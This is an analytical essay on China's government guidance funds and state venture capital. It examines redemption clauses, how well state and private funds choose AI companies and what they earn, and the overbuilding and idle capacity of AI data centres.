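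A reinvestment requirement can weaken profit discipline while making a company less patient. Local officials whose city gets its factory and jobs may not mind much if the shares lose value, but they may be disappointed if a profitable company moves to another province. A start-up can therefore face heavy pressure from local officials but hardly any pressure to make money.

The people who manage the state's shares have to worry about losses, because the rules for state-owned companies aim to prevent what Chinese law calls the loss of state assets. The law firm Han Kun explains in its guide to redemption disputes (2025) that a state-owned company selling a stake normally needs an independent valuation. If the price is below 90% of that valuation, the company must halt the sale until whoever approved the deal agrees. Funds that governments set up directly follow separate local rules. A manager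 who sells cheaply may have to explain the decision to superiors, so demanding the original investment back with interest is much easier to justify.

A court in Dalian accepted this reasoning in 2019. An investment company had put 30 million yuan into a business whose shareholder promised to buy the stake back under certain conditions. Nobody had done the valuation that state-asset rules require. The court enforced the promise anyway, on the grounds that selling the stake for the full 30 million plus 10% a year could not be a loss of state assets. Other courts have been stricter. In 2016 a Wuhan court refused to order payment of 87 million yuan because no valuation had been done.

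For private managers at the bottom of the chain, the problem is instead that their funds have fixed lives. The credit-rating agency China Lianhe (联合资信, 2025) found that the amount of money in funds running past their original terms kept growing because companies were still struggling to list. Wang says Chinese funds are set up with shorter lives than Western ones.

### Who actually manages the money?

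Accounts of guidance funds disagree about whether officials or private firms act as general partner, and each description is right for some funds. In the national guidance fund, state-backed institutions manage the upper tiers. CICC Capital, part of the investment bank CICC, owns 51% of the company that runs the Beijing-region fund, according to Securities Times. Private venture firms typically manage the sub-funds, Wang reports, and officials say they will choose these managers competitively.

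State-owned investment companies usually manage local governments' direct investments in companies. One of them, E-Town Capital, is the investment arm of a development zone in Beijing and had 123 billion yuan of assets in mid-2024. Liang told KrASIA that 20–30% of state capital used to go directly to start-ups and that this share was rising. Seven of the ten investors that did the most deals in China in 2025 had state backing, according to the news site Huanqiu (环球网).

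State-backed firms now make up a much larger share of fund managers and run a much larger share of the money. In 2019, state-controlled firms made up 12.8% of the managers of yuan funds and ran about 31% of the money, according to figures from the data company Zero2IPO cited in an earlier Han Kun article on state-backed funds. By mid-2026, state-backed firms made up just over a third of managers and ran 71% of the capital, according to Caixin. The two counts define state backing differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

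Officials sometimes make investment choices even when the general partner is a private firm. Wang writes that some guidance funds, though formally passive investors, insist on reviewing every decision, and some veto or choose companies.

### How a redemption clause works

Investors' main tool for demanding their money back is the redemption clause, which can require the founder as well as the company to buy back their shares. With this clause, an investor can keep the shares if the company does well and demand repayment as a creditor if it does badly.

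The law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2026) surveyed about 250 venture and private equity deals it had worked on that closed in 2025, and found the clause in 79.7% of them, the lowest share in nine years. The clause was more common in deals where investors held shares in a mainland company (86.5%) than in those made through an offshore company (66.2%), usually in the Cayman Islands. State-backed investors took part in nearly 40% of all deals and more than half of the mainland ones, so companies with state money are probably more likely than average to have signed such a clause. The survey covers one leading firm's clients and may not represent smaller deals.

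Wang's figure of more than 80% therefore still holds for mainland deals, but no longer quite for all deals. Wang also writes that founders are personally liable about two thirds of the time. Han Kun found that the company alone was liable in only 16.6% of the deals with a clause. Allowing for a few unusual arrangements, founders had some liability in about four fifths of those deals. That is roughly two thirds of all deals, with or without a clause, which may be what Wang's second figure refers to.

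The most common triggers are a serious breach of contract, which appears in 94% of the clauses, and failure to list on a stock exchange by a deadline, which appears in 83%. About 40% of the listing deadlines fall three to five years after the investment, and another 41% fall later, mostly in early rounds. According to PitchBook, the median time for Chinese AI companies to reach an exit was nearly ten years in 2025, so even a fairly successful company might miss a five-year deadline.

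The price is usually the original investment plus interest. Han Kun puts the average rate at 8.03% a year for simple interest and 8.33% for compound interest. After five years, an investor who paid 100 million yuan could claim about 140 million with simple interest or 149 million with compound interest. A start-up that has just failed to list seldom has that much cash.

A third of the clauses also let an investor demand repayment as soon as another investor does. Investors from later rounds have the most reason to want this, because their listing deadlines tend to come later, when the money could be gone. One impatient shareholder can therefore start something like a bank run, even if the others would have waited.

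### Why investors pursue founders

Founders end up liable because Chinese law makes it hard for a company to buy back its own shares. A buyback takes money that creditors might need, so courts require the company to formally reduce its capital first. In a limited liability company, the usual form for a mainland start-up, all shareholders must consent to a reduction that pays out only one of them. Han Kun (汉坤, 2025) explains that a draft interpretation by the Supreme People's Court would also stop investors from using penalty clauses against the company to avoid these rules. Investors can avoid these limits with a contract that makes the founder buy the shares, which courts generally enforce.

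Redemption has become a common way for investors to exit as listings have fallen. Han Kun's guide counts 1,031 exits by redemption in 2024, or 28% of all exits, up from 604 the year before, while exits through listings fell from 2,122 to 1,333. Among 1,089 published court cases from 2020 to 2024, investors won at least part of their claim in 84.5% of first-instance decisions. In a sample from Beijing, investors pursued founders alone in 65% of cases, founders and the company together in 25%, and the company alone in 10%.

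Published redemption cases fell from 374 in 2020 to 89 in 2024, but they are an incomplete measure of the conflict, because many contracts send disputes to confidential arbitration and the courts may also have published fewer judgments. The Shenzhen Court of International Arbitration took 8,700 investment and financing disputes in 2024, about twice as many as in 2022, though not all of these involved redemptions.

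Investors who win a case rarely get their money back. In cases that reach enforcement, they recover less than 10% on average, according to Han Kun's guide. Lifeng Partners, a Shanghai law firm, analysed hundreds of decisions in 2024 and found that investors won more than 80% of them but few were repaid in full, according to Caixin's *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026).

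Founders can lose a great deal even when the investor gains very little. Courts can seize their assets, restrict their travel and put them on a national blacklist of debtors, which according to Chambers effectively stops them from starting another company. China has no national personal bankruptcy law that would let them clear the debt. Investors can also pursue a founder's spouse after the founder dies. After the film company Galloping Horse missed a listing deadline at the end of 2013 and its founder died, CCB International Culture, an investor linked to the state-owned China Construction Bank, pursued his widow, and the courts treated the obligation as a joint marital debt (Yue 2024, *Wave of Litigation Exits in the Primary Market*).

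In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, founders with bad projects still gain by applying for funding, but a founder who could lose a home under a redemption clause has good reason not to apply, even if the investor would recover almost nothing by suing. So redemption clauses can harden budget constraints in a market that the state largely funds. They also deter honest founders with risky projects, whom patient capital is supposed to help.

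In an August 2024 answer, the Supreme People's Court advised that if a contract sets no period for using the right, investors should use it within a reasonable time of no more than six months. A contract can set a longer period. Wang describes the guidance too broadly, as requiring investors to use the right within six months of the trigger. In September 2025 the court published a draft that keeps the idea of a reasonable time but gives no number of months, and the time would start when the founder asks the investor to decide, according to a Han Kun article from December 2025. Han Kun's lawyers had just settled a case worth more than 200 million yuan in which the investor had waited two and a half years before asking for repayment.

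The six-month advice still makes waiting risky for an investor whose contract sets no period. Waiting is often sensible if the company might recover, but the investor could lose the right to be repaid. This risk is especially awkward for the manager of a state fund, because letting a valuable claim lapse could look like losing a state asset.

### How often do state funds sue?

The best evidence comes from Shenzhen Capital Group, a large venture firm that the city government founded with commercial shareholders. Yue found that between the start of 2023 and mid-2024 the firm advertised for lawyers to handle 41 lawsuits, 35 of them about redemption. Most arose because a company had failed to list in time. After the notices attracted attention, they were hidden on the procurement website.

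The 35 lawsuits amount to about 2% of the 1,822 projects the group had invested in. This percentage doesn't measure how lenient the group is, because many of those companies had already listed or had not reached a deadline. A better test would be the share of triggered clauses that end in a lawsuit, calculated separately for state and private funds. Han Kun's analysis of court cases doesn't separate state from private plaintiffs, so it can't show whether state funds sue more often.

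Lawyers' experience suggests that state investors are, if anything, quicker than private ones to demand repayment. Han Kun's guide says that private investors may hold off if a company still has a chance of listing, but state-owned companies usually send a redemption notice as soon as the condition is met, because their internal risk controls are stricter. The guide advises founders who take state money to prepare for this. According to Yue, some fund managers sue mainly to placate their own limited partners.

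State investors have also gone to court to make fund managers buy out their stakes. The trustee of a government guidance fund accused a manager of several breaches, including breaking limits on where it could invest, and demanded that the manager and another investor buy out the fund's stake. A Beijing court ruled for the trustee in 2021, noting the trustee's duty to preserve and increase the value of state assets. A manager that may have to buy out a government fund is likely to be stricter with the companies it invests in.

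### Have new rules made state funds more patient?

Beijing knows about these problems. In June 2024 the State Council issued 17 measures on venture capital. One promised to exempt managers of state and government funds from blame if they had done their duty, according to a summary from Zhengzhou's city government (郑州市政府). The State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions* on government investment funds (January 2025) added detail. Under this guidance, evaluators should tolerate normal investment risks and should not judge a fund only by the profit or loss of one project or one year. Venture funds can have longer terms and less frequent evaluations, and officials should not interfere in particular investment decisions.

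The Guiding Opinions forbid governments to set up funds for the purpose of luring companies to their area, but only encourage them to reduce or abolish reinvestment ratios. They also encourage governments to excuse honest failure when investments lose money, but leave the governments to set the standards. The same document warns of punishment for employees who neglect their duties. A cautious manager would want to know where a bad investment becomes negligence, and the document draws no clear line between them.

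The national guidance fund goes further, because officials said at its launch that it would have no reinvestment requirement. That applies to the national fund's own money, but it does not obviously stop a city that invests in the same sub-fund from setting its own condition.

In January 2026 the NDRC issued trial rules on where government funds may invest. Each province must draw up a list of priority sectors, and funds should avoid following the crowd into fashionable industries. Funds also may not use debt disguised as equity to add to local governments' hidden borrowing. This ban applies to debt that governments take on, so it doesn't cover redemption clauses, which are promises that founders make to investors. The rules have no provision for tolerating losses.

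Shanghai has done more to turn the principle into a procedure. In April 2026 its state-asset regulator issued guidelines for city-owned companies' investment funds, acknowledging that such funds are long-term and risky. An official explanation links the guidelines to separate trial measures on how to assess these funds and when to excuse their managers. The effect of these rules will depend on whether managers are excused when large investments fail.

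Some evidence suggests that practice has changed. One adviser told KrASIA that government investment officers, who used to care only about meeting targets for land use, now ask whether a product has a market. Shenzhen's 10-billion-yuan angel fund of funds offers to give up some of its gains to other investors to attract good managers. But Wang, who interviewed investors and start-up employees in China for the August 2026 account, still found that reinvestment requirements were popular with officials and that investors were enforcing redemption clauses aggressively.

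The share of Han Kun's deals with redemption clauses fell from 91.5% in 2023 to 79.7% in 2025, but the three likely reasons Han Kun gives have little to do with official tolerance. More deals are at an early stage, where investors often leave strict terms for a later round. Founders have read about the lawsuits and resist the clause. More of the companies operate mainly in the United States, where such clauses are rare. The clauses that remain have also become harsher, and fewer make the company the only party liable.

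The national guidance fund is too new to settle the matter. Xinhua's and Ouyang's reports on its launch didn't mention any limit on redemption clauses. If its sub-funds set the usual deadlines of three to five years, the first companies they backed in 2026 will have to list by 2029 to 2031 or face repayment demands. That is at least 14 years before the fund itself is due to close.

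## Do state funds choose worse AI companies than private funds?

Redemption clauses and audits apply only after a state fund has chosen a company, so the fund's losses depend first on that choice. State funds have backed AI companies that had developed less software than the ones private funds picked, but the state-backed companies then grew quickly. Fund managers with state owners report lower returns than private managers, but those figures cover every sector. The main studies don't report what state funds have earned on AI.

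A weak company can be a good investment if the price is low enough. A fund that pays 10 million yuan for a tenth of an unpromising company triples its money if the company later sells for 300 million. A fund that pays 100 million for a tenth of a famous one just breaks even if that company sells for a billion.

### Less software at the start

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. They began with 1,863 government funds with $912 billion of capital by mid-2023. Because most of this money goes into other funds, they used company registration records to trace shareholdings through up to four layers, until they reached a business that sold something. This linked more than 90% of the money to 45,419 operating companies.

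They then identified the AI companies among these using the business description that every Chinese company registers. They counted a company as AI if its description contained one of about a dozen terms, including "machine learning" and "facial recognition" but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". These terms are broad enough that they could include a maker of conveyor belts, and they gave 1.4 million AI companies, far more than compete with DeepSeek.

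Only 9,623 of these 1.4 million companies received any state money, though SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford University summary, describes 23% of the money as going to the whole group. Beraja and colleagues still put the total at $184 billion, while PitchBook's highest annual figure for Chinese AI venture deals, from investors of every kind, is $23.3 billion. The gap suggests that much of the $184 billion went to businesses PitchBook wouldn't count as AI.

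By this broad definition, private funds put 21% of their money into AI, about the same share as state funds. But the average company they backed had produced three times as much AI software by the time of investment as the average state-backed company. State-backed companies had still produced more than companies without venture funding, so the state funds weren't choosing at random.

Geography probably explains part of the gap. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. State funds are spread more evenly, and many have to invest locally. A city fund in a poor inland province may pick the best local AI company and still back one that a Shanghai investor would have rejected.

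Beraja and colleagues find some evidence that local knowledge helps. Companies backed by a fund from their own region had about as much software at the start as companies backed by funds from elsewhere, but substantially more by 2023. This was true of both state and private funds. The researchers read this as a sign that local funds can spot promise that doesn't show up in the data. But a city can also help a company after investing in it, and the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from that help rather than from choosing better companies.

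### Fast growth from a low base

After investment, the state-backed AI companies' software output grew by around 500% by the end of 2023, faster than that of the privately backed companies. Beraja and colleagues say this conflicts with theories centred on corruption, biased officials or wasted resources.

The growth rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that starts with fewer programs can grow faster while adding fewer. If a state-backed company goes from two programs to twelve, it has grown by 500%. If a privately backed company goes from six to twenty-four, it has grown by only 300%, but it has added eighteen programs, compared with ten, and widened its lead. Something similar happened in the real data, where the privately backed companies still had more software in total at the end.

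The number of programs is also a poor measure of their value, because it doesn't include sales or profit. A program with no users counts as much as one that runs a thousand factories. The state may also be the customer. Beraja and colleagues estimate that the Chinese government buys $5.6 billion of AI a year, and a city that owns part of a company has a reason to buy from it. Software written for such a contract would count as growth even if no one else wanted it.

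It is also hard to tell whose money made a company grow. Of the 9,623 state-backed AI companies, 4,115 also had private investors. Companies with only state money might have grown without it, since a fund that chooses well will pick companies that were about to grow anyway. Beraja and colleagues partly address this by comparing companies with similar starting output, but two companies with three programs each can still have very different founders.

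I take the result as evidence against the crudest view of state funds, that they hand money to companies that do nothing with it. It doesn't show that the money was well spent, and Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justifies the investment.

### Do private investors follow the state?

In about 71% of AI companies with both state and private investors, the state invested first. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat a state investment as a signal, especially where they have little other information.

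The 71% figure excludes companies that private investors never joined. It works out to roughly 2,900 companies that had state money first and private money later. Another 5,500 had state money and no private fund. So only around 35% of the about 8,400 AI companies that started with state money had attracted a private fund by 2023, though some of the younger ones may still do so.

The order of investments doesn't establish a cause either. A city fund that happens to join an early round will have invested before the private funds in later rounds, even if they ignore it. The state fund might also have chosen a company that private investors were already interested in.

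Beraja and colleagues have better evidence than the order in which the funds invested. Private funds were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in a company directly than when state money had arrived through another fund. The route shouldn't make much difference if only the cash mattered, so private funds may also have been relying on the government fund's judgment of the company. The effect was also stronger for companies with little software, where an investor would have more use for someone else's opinion.

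But private investors may follow the state into a company for reasons besides its quality. A direct state stake may mean that the company will get its permits, or a contract with the city. Beraja and colleagues accept that government connections, and the chance to profit from corruption, could be part of the attraction. A private fund that invests for those reasons may make money, but its investment doesn't confirm that the state picked a good company.

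Some of the money that follows a state fund's investment also comes from the state. *Does governmental venture capital (GVC) advance green innovation?*, which covers Chinese companies from 2009 to 2018, found that companies attracted more money from private investors and other government sources after a state fund invested. A second city's fund may be following the first city's policy rather than making its own judgement.

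### Managers who would rather have other investors

Most state money passes through a general partner, so the quality of the companies it funds depends partly on which fund managers are willing to take it. Colonnelli, Li and Liu tested this willingness in *Investing with the Government* (2023). In late 2019, they and the data company Zero2IPO asked 688 Chinese fund managers to rate 20 invented profiles of limited partners from 1 to 10. The profiles varied randomly in size, location, government ties and other features. Zero2IPO promised to use the ratings to introduce managers to real investors, which gave the managers a reason to answer honestly.

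The randomisation matters because real state investors also tend to be bigger and to favour certain industries, so a manager who turns one down might be objecting to its size or industry focus rather than its state ownership. Managers were also told to assume that the investor already wanted to work with them.

On average, managers rated investors with government ties slightly lower, by 0.114 points on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 6.4, and the difference was about 6% of the ratings' standard deviation. Colonnelli and colleagues compared this dislike with managers' preference for large investors and estimate that the typical manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid government ties. That figure makes the dislike sound stronger than it was, and they acknowledge that the experiment wasn't designed to measure magnitudes precisely.

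The differences between managers are more informative than the average:

| Ratings compared | Effect of government ties (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| By all managers | −0.11 |
| By private managers | −0.17 |
| By managers with some state ownership | +0.02, indistinguishable from zero |
| By all managers, for ties to central government | −0.33 |
| By all managers, for ties to provincial government | −0.11 |
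| By all managers, for ties to local government | +0.11, indistinguishable from zero |

The dislike was strongest among the private managers with the best track records. The figure for central government is less reliable than it looks because it is based on a single phrase in the profiles.

Colonnelli and colleagues went back to 361 of the managers in 2021 and asked about the advantages and disadvantages of state investors. The most common complaint was interference in investment decisions. Managers worried less about the state's attitude to risk or its time horizon, which counts against the idea that impatience is the main problem with state money. The main advantage they saw was help from local governments, which may explain why they didn't mind local investors.

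In a parallel experiment with 312 limited partners, existing government money was the trait that most attracted them to a manager, although managers themselves would rather avoid state investors. Colonnelli and colleagues suggest that a state investor may make a fund more valuable by helping it deal with the bureaucracy, but take so much of the benefit that the manager would be happier without that investor.

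The experiment suggests that state investors may end up with worse managers because the best ones turn them down. The usual explanation is that officials favour their friends. State investors and state-owned managers paired up about 1.6 times as often as they would have by chance, and Colonnelli and colleagues argue that this may partly reflect the state's failure to attract the best private managers. Those managers can raise money elsewhere, while one with a mediocre record has to accept whatever conditions the state attaches.

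The experiment took place in 2019, when good managers had alternatives to state money. State money has since come to dominate the market, and many managers who disliked it have presumably taken it anyway. The shift could have improved the average quality of the managers who invest for the state, or driven some of the best ones out of the business. We can't tell which from the experiment, and it didn't include start-up founders, who may feel differently about state money.

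### A preference for established companies

Qian and Xu's theory predicted that funders who can't easily stop bad projects would become too cautious about starting them. The clearest evidence of this caution is in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026), which covers 415,662 venture investments in all sectors, about a quarter of them by government funds. Compared with private funds, government funds chose older companies with more registered capital and put more of their money into manufacturing.

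Cheng and colleagues attribute this to familiar pressures on state investors, who fear losing capital and want visible results. Many state investors are also assessed every year, which pushes them toward quick returns, according to Caixin's *Impatient State Investors Hamstring Drive for Patient Capital to Lead Growth* (2024).

This and the finding that state money usually comes first in AI companies can both hold, because the 71% covers only companies that ended up with both kinds of investor. A start-up that raised private money in its first year and never took state money isn't in that group, but it lowers the average age of the companies in private portfolios. AI may also differ from other sectors.

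Together, the two studies suggest that state funds prefer older companies with solid balance sheets to younger ones with more software. That preference would be sensible for a manager who expects an audit, but it would be a poor way to find a company like DeepSeek, which had a short history and, at first, little to show an investment committee.

The most cautious choice a fund can make is not to invest. Of the 1,849 guidance funds in Zero2IPO's records at the end of 2021, only 633 had ever invested in a company or another fund. The rest had backed no bad companies, but they hadn't helped good ones either. One of these inactive funds was set up in 2016 in Guiyang, the capital of the poor inland province of Guizhou, to invest in big data. The provincial leader behind the plan was transferred the following year. Guizhou had attracted data centres owned by companies based elsewhere, but it had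 few young data companies for a fund to back.

### Effects on companies the state didn't choose

A fund can pick good companies and still do harm if it draws money away from better ones. Researchers have to look at whole cities instead of portfolios to detect this harm.

Cheng and colleagues use the 2014 revision of the Budget Law to study what happens when cities switch from subsidies to venture funds. The revision made it harder for local governments to subsidise companies, so cities that had relied heavily on subsidies had more reason to switch. If those cities then changed differently from the rest, the switch may be the reason.

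State and private deals both rose more in the cities that had subsidised more. Cheng and colleagues' estimates imply that a city with twice the subsidies of another, relative to its economy, saw about 30% more state deals and 27% more private deals after the reform than it otherwise would have. It also saw about 5% fewer new companies, although these had more registered capital. The researchers take this to mean that state funds are more selective than subsidy programmes and deter weak entrants.

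I am less sure about that last step. Registered capital measures how much money a company's owners have committed, and plenty of good software companies start with little. A simpler explanation for fewer companies appearing when a city cuts subsidies is that some would have existed only to collect them. The rise in private deals also has a simpler explanation, since a company that has lost a grant has to look for money elsewhere.

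*The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital*, Isabelle Zhang's 2025 article for the European Corporate Governance Institute, uses 20 years of data on 280 Chinese cities to examine what happened when a city set up a government venture programme. Zhang reports that early-stage investment rose but fewer new companies were founded overall. The number of new companies increased in sectors that the government favoured and fell in the others.

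| | Cheng and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Cities compared | Those that had relied more on subsidies and those that had relied less | Those with a state venture programme and those without |
| New companies | Fewer, with more registered capital | Fewer overall, more in favoured sectors |
| Venture investment | More state and private deals | More early-stage investment |
| Patents | More grants and more citations | Fewer invention patents, more design patents |

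The two studies differ most on patents. Cheng and colleagues find increases in patent grants and citations, but only the increase in citations remains when they allow for different trends in each province. Zhang finds a fall in invention patents, which examiners review in substance, and a rise in design patents, which are granted without that review.

Both could be right, because they make different comparisons. State venture funds might produce better research than the subsidies they replaced and still do worse than no programme at all. Zhang's comparison is more relevant to whether state funds choose worse than private ones, because Cheng and colleagues mainly compare two ways for the state to spend money.

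Zhang also interviewed 22 investors, advisers and lawyers, who described private funds adjusting their portfolios to match the government's priorities. This gave the funds access to later funding and an easier path to a stock listing. Some programmes also exempt managers from liability for losses in approved sectors, while managers who invest in other sectors face more legal risk than usual. If a city's list of approved sectors includes AI, this helps AI founders and hurts founders in unlisted industries. A comparison of state-backed and privately backed AI companies would not show this harm, because it falls on companies outside AI.

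State money seems to steer companies toward AI. *Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation* found that, among start-ups outside the core AI industry that received venture money between 2010 and 2019, those with state backing produced significantly more AI patents than those with private backing. The effect was weaker in regions with more corruption. However, a start-up that knows its investor wants AI has a reason to file AI patents even if it has little use for them. Zhang's design patents illustrate this risk when officials can count patents more easily than they can judge their value.

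### Choices during the trade war

The US tariffs imposed on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019 let researchers compare how state and private funds responded to the same bad news. In *Coming to the Rescue* (2022), Chen, Gong and Li studied 5,518 venture funds that had invested in manufacturing. They counted a fund as a state fund if the government owned at least 20% of it.

Private funds pulled back sharply from the industries the tariffs hit hardest. Their probability of investing fell by 2.3 to 2.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.6%. Government funds' probability fell by only 0.7 points, compared with an average of 3.7%. The chance of a successful stock listing dropped equally for both, so better prospects of selling don't explain why government funds kept investing.

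The government funds were selective when they kept investing after others stopped. They took part in fewer first rounds and concentrated on companies that already had investors, particularly those with more patents. Among start-ups in the exposed industries, doubling the number of patent applications raised the chance of getting government money by about 3.6 percentage points. This is some evidence against the prediction, from the theory of soft budget constraints, that such funds rescue bad companies.

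That is some of the best evidence that state funds can tell companies apart under pressure. But the usual doubt about whether patents measure innovation may be stronger here. Start-ups in exposed industries also filed more patents where government funds had been more active, mostly among companies with private investors. Chen, Gong and Li think the start-ups were innovating more to compete for state money, but they may have filed some of the extra patents just to attract that money.

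The published version, *Industrial policy in a new era* (2026), keeps the main findings. Both versions are about manufacturing, where a fund can inspect a company's factory and patents. A state fund would have less to inspect at a small company that trains AI models.

### What have state funds earned?

Colonnelli and colleagues also compared fund managers' returns between 2015 and 2019. Managers with some state ownership had an internal rate of return of 23.5%, against 31.2% for private managers. The gap was larger in the researchers' statistical comparisons, at 10.5 to 17.2 percentage points, depending on whether they adjusted for size and location.

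These figures cover partly state-owned fund managers across all sectors. They don't show how state money performed when private managers invested it. Managers reported their own returns, and fewer than 1,000 of the 6,308 in the database had usable figures.

An internal rate of return is the annual growth rate that would account for the money going into an investment and coming out of it. For shares a fund still owns, it depends on an estimate of their value. If a fund pays 100 million yuan for shares and values them at 200 million three years later, its return is 26% a year, even though it hasn't received any cash. If it sells them for the same 200 million after ten years, its return is 7.2% a year. A reported return of 31% in a rising market may therefore be due as much to valuations as to skill.

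*Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021), a research review, reports that companies whose fund managers were partly state-owned were more likely than others to go public, while companies whose managers were wholly state-owned seemed to do worse. It also reports that government-backed funds as a group sold their shares for a smaller multiple of what they had paid.

A fund that buys into mature companies can have more listings but lower multiples, because those companies have a good chance of listing but earlier investors have already made most of the gain. Political connections may also help a company through China's heavily regulated listing process, according to the review, so a listing is a poor test of whether the fund chose well.

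A state fund can also earn little and still do some good for the market around it. Fei (2018) studied a central government programme from 1999 to 2013 and found that it attracted both private and state investment and doubled the number of successful companies. The benefits were largest in less developed regions and while the venture industry was young. Government funds still underperformed private ones. Private funds are now well established in the big cities, so another state fund in Beijing or Shenzhen will probably help less than one did then.

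For AI companies, there aren't even imperfect figures comparing the returns of state and private funds. Beraja and colleagues identify which AI companies the state backed and how much software those companies wrote, but don't report what the funds received when they sold their stakes. Colonnelli and colleagues have returns, but no complete record of the cash that moved between investors, funds and companies. A fair test would compare state and private funds that bought shares in AI companies in the same year and at the same stage, counting the companies that failed as well as those that listed. It would also take years, because exits are now so slow that a typical stake bought in 2020 won't turn into cash until about 2030.

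## How much capital has been wasted, and can waste still build an industry?

A state fund can pick a sound company and still lose its money if dozens of other cities back companies that make the same thing. Comparing funds' choices won't reveal this loss, because it comes from the number of similar projects rather than the quality of any one. Critics of China's AI boom see too many similar projects in data centres, language models and humanoid robots. Defenders reply that the same sort of crowding gave China its lead in electric cars.

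### How one signal draws a crowd

Crowding starts when Beijing names a priority. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Arcesati notes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that these numbers are less targets than signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts, and that even local governments short of cash have joined in. According to Wang, provinces and cities then rewrite the mandates of their guidance funds, private venture firms shift their portfolios, and founders move into the favoured sector.

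Cities therefore end up with similar plans. The business blog Saige Dadao (赛格大道, 2026), in *全国500座智算中心*, cites a count of the industries that cities name in their five-year plans for 2026–2030. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 257 include drones and other low-flying aircraft, 217 include advanced equipment, 119 include AI and 113 include chips.

Each city's choice to back a company may be sensible even if the cities' combined spending is wasteful. Suppose the market for some kind of robot has room for five profitable makers, each worth 10 billion yuan to its home city, and backing a company costs 1 billion. If 20 cities each back one and the odds are equal, each has a one-in-four chance of hosting a profitable maker, which is worth 2.5 billion yuan on average. More cities would gain by joining until there were 50. Together they would then have spent 50 billion yuan to get five profitable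 makers worth 50 billion in total, and the country would have had five with only 20 cities spending.

The example leaves out a benefit of having many contenders. Nobody knows beforehand who the best five will be, so twenty may well produce better winners than five would. The case for overbuilding depends on how much this selection is worth, which varies by industry. Twenty robot designs might teach everyone something, but a city that builds the four-hundredth data centre to a standard design learns very little that the first few builders didn't know.

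### Idle data centres in a shortage

China's data-centre boom took off in 2022 with a national project called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which aimed to serve eastern cities from western provinces, where energy is cheaper. Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centres jumped from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024 (Malay Mail, 2025).

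Wang writes that developers proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, one of a few figures that accounts of the boom tend to repeat. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* credits the number to KZ Consulting but puts all 500 in 2023. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* spreads them over two years and adds that at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024. Both articles draw on a report in MIT Technology Review. Whichever period is right, many of the projects were still planned or under construction when the boom faltered.

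The other two familiar claims come from Reuters in July 2025. Four unnamed sources estimated that centres ran at 20–30% of capacity. Reuters also put the number of cancelled projects at more than 100 over the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. A city that drops a project before building it saves most of the money, so the number of cancellations doesn't show how much was wasted.

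Demand has since grown sharply. Chinese AI models processed about 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to official figures in *警惕算力泡沫* (科技四少, 2026), from the technology blog Keji Sishao. Good chips became scarce. The monthly rent for a server with Nvidia's H100 chips around Beijing rose from 65,000 yuan in June 2026 to 96,000 in November, according to *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (中财网, 2026), from the financial site CFi. Economic Daily's *"算力荒""算力躺"并存怎么破* (经济日报, 2026) reports that a leading model company stopped taking new subscribers because it was nearly out of computing capacity.

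Yet the same newspaper says that more than 60% of China's AI computing power sits idle. The figures behind such statements measure different things:

| Figure | Period | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | End of June 2026 | Share of rack space that holds equipment, in computing facilities of all kinds | Industry ministry |
| 36.8% | 2025 | Chip-hours used, as a share of chip-hours available for AI | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
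| Under 30% | Mid-2026 | Useful output, as a share of the chips' rated output | Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud |

The ministry's figure, from Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (新华社, 2026), is the most favourable because it counts machines installed in racks, whether or not they have work to do. The 36.8% utilisation rate is a better measure of idleness, but it is older than some sources imply. Economic Daily gave it as the current rate in November 2026, as Guo Jin (郭进, 2026) had two weeks earlier in *让500座智算中心"好用又赚钱"*. Saige Dadao attributes it to the academy's data for 2025, when centres supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours and customers used 1.4 billion.

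Those 3.8 billion hours also seem too few to cover the whole country. They equal about 434,000 chips running all year. An exaflops is a billion billion calculations per second, and an H100 performs roughly a thousandth of that. If all 434,000 chips were that fast, they would provide about 434 exaflops. Official growth figures imply that China had about 1,050 exaflops in September 2025, so the 36.8% figure probably leaves out more than half of the country's AI computing power. If the missing part includes the internet companies' own clusters, which Economic Daily describes as fully loaded, the national rate is higher than 36.8%.

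Zhang Jin got the 30% figure by multiplying two factors, 0.5 for how fully the chips are loaded and 0.6 for how efficiently they run. Half the capacity is idle, and the other half runs at 60% of its rated speed. Even a centre with customers around the clock would score only 60%. Keji Sishao therefore misreads the figure when it says that 70 yuan of every 100 invested in computing power does nothing. Zhang's employer sells cloud services in competition with many of these centres.

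According to a JPMorgan report, 80% of Chinese data centres may be idle. The news site Guancha objects in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (观察者网, 2026) that this figure lumps ordinary data centres together with those built for AI, but it accepts that many new local centres have hardly any work. It repeats an example from Science and Technology Daily of a centre in western China with about a thousand chips. Equipment filled less than half the racks and ran at under 30% of capacity, while the centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate.

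The idle capacity belongs mainly to local state-owned platforms, traditional data-centre companies and small operators. Guo Jin finds that the three state telecoms operators have 28% of the market and make money overall, so state ownership alone doesn't explain the problem. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips have more customers than they can serve, while most centres with lesser-known brands sit idle. Among centres with around a thousand chips, the best run at 60–85% of capacity, while most that are state-owned or in western China run at 25–45%.

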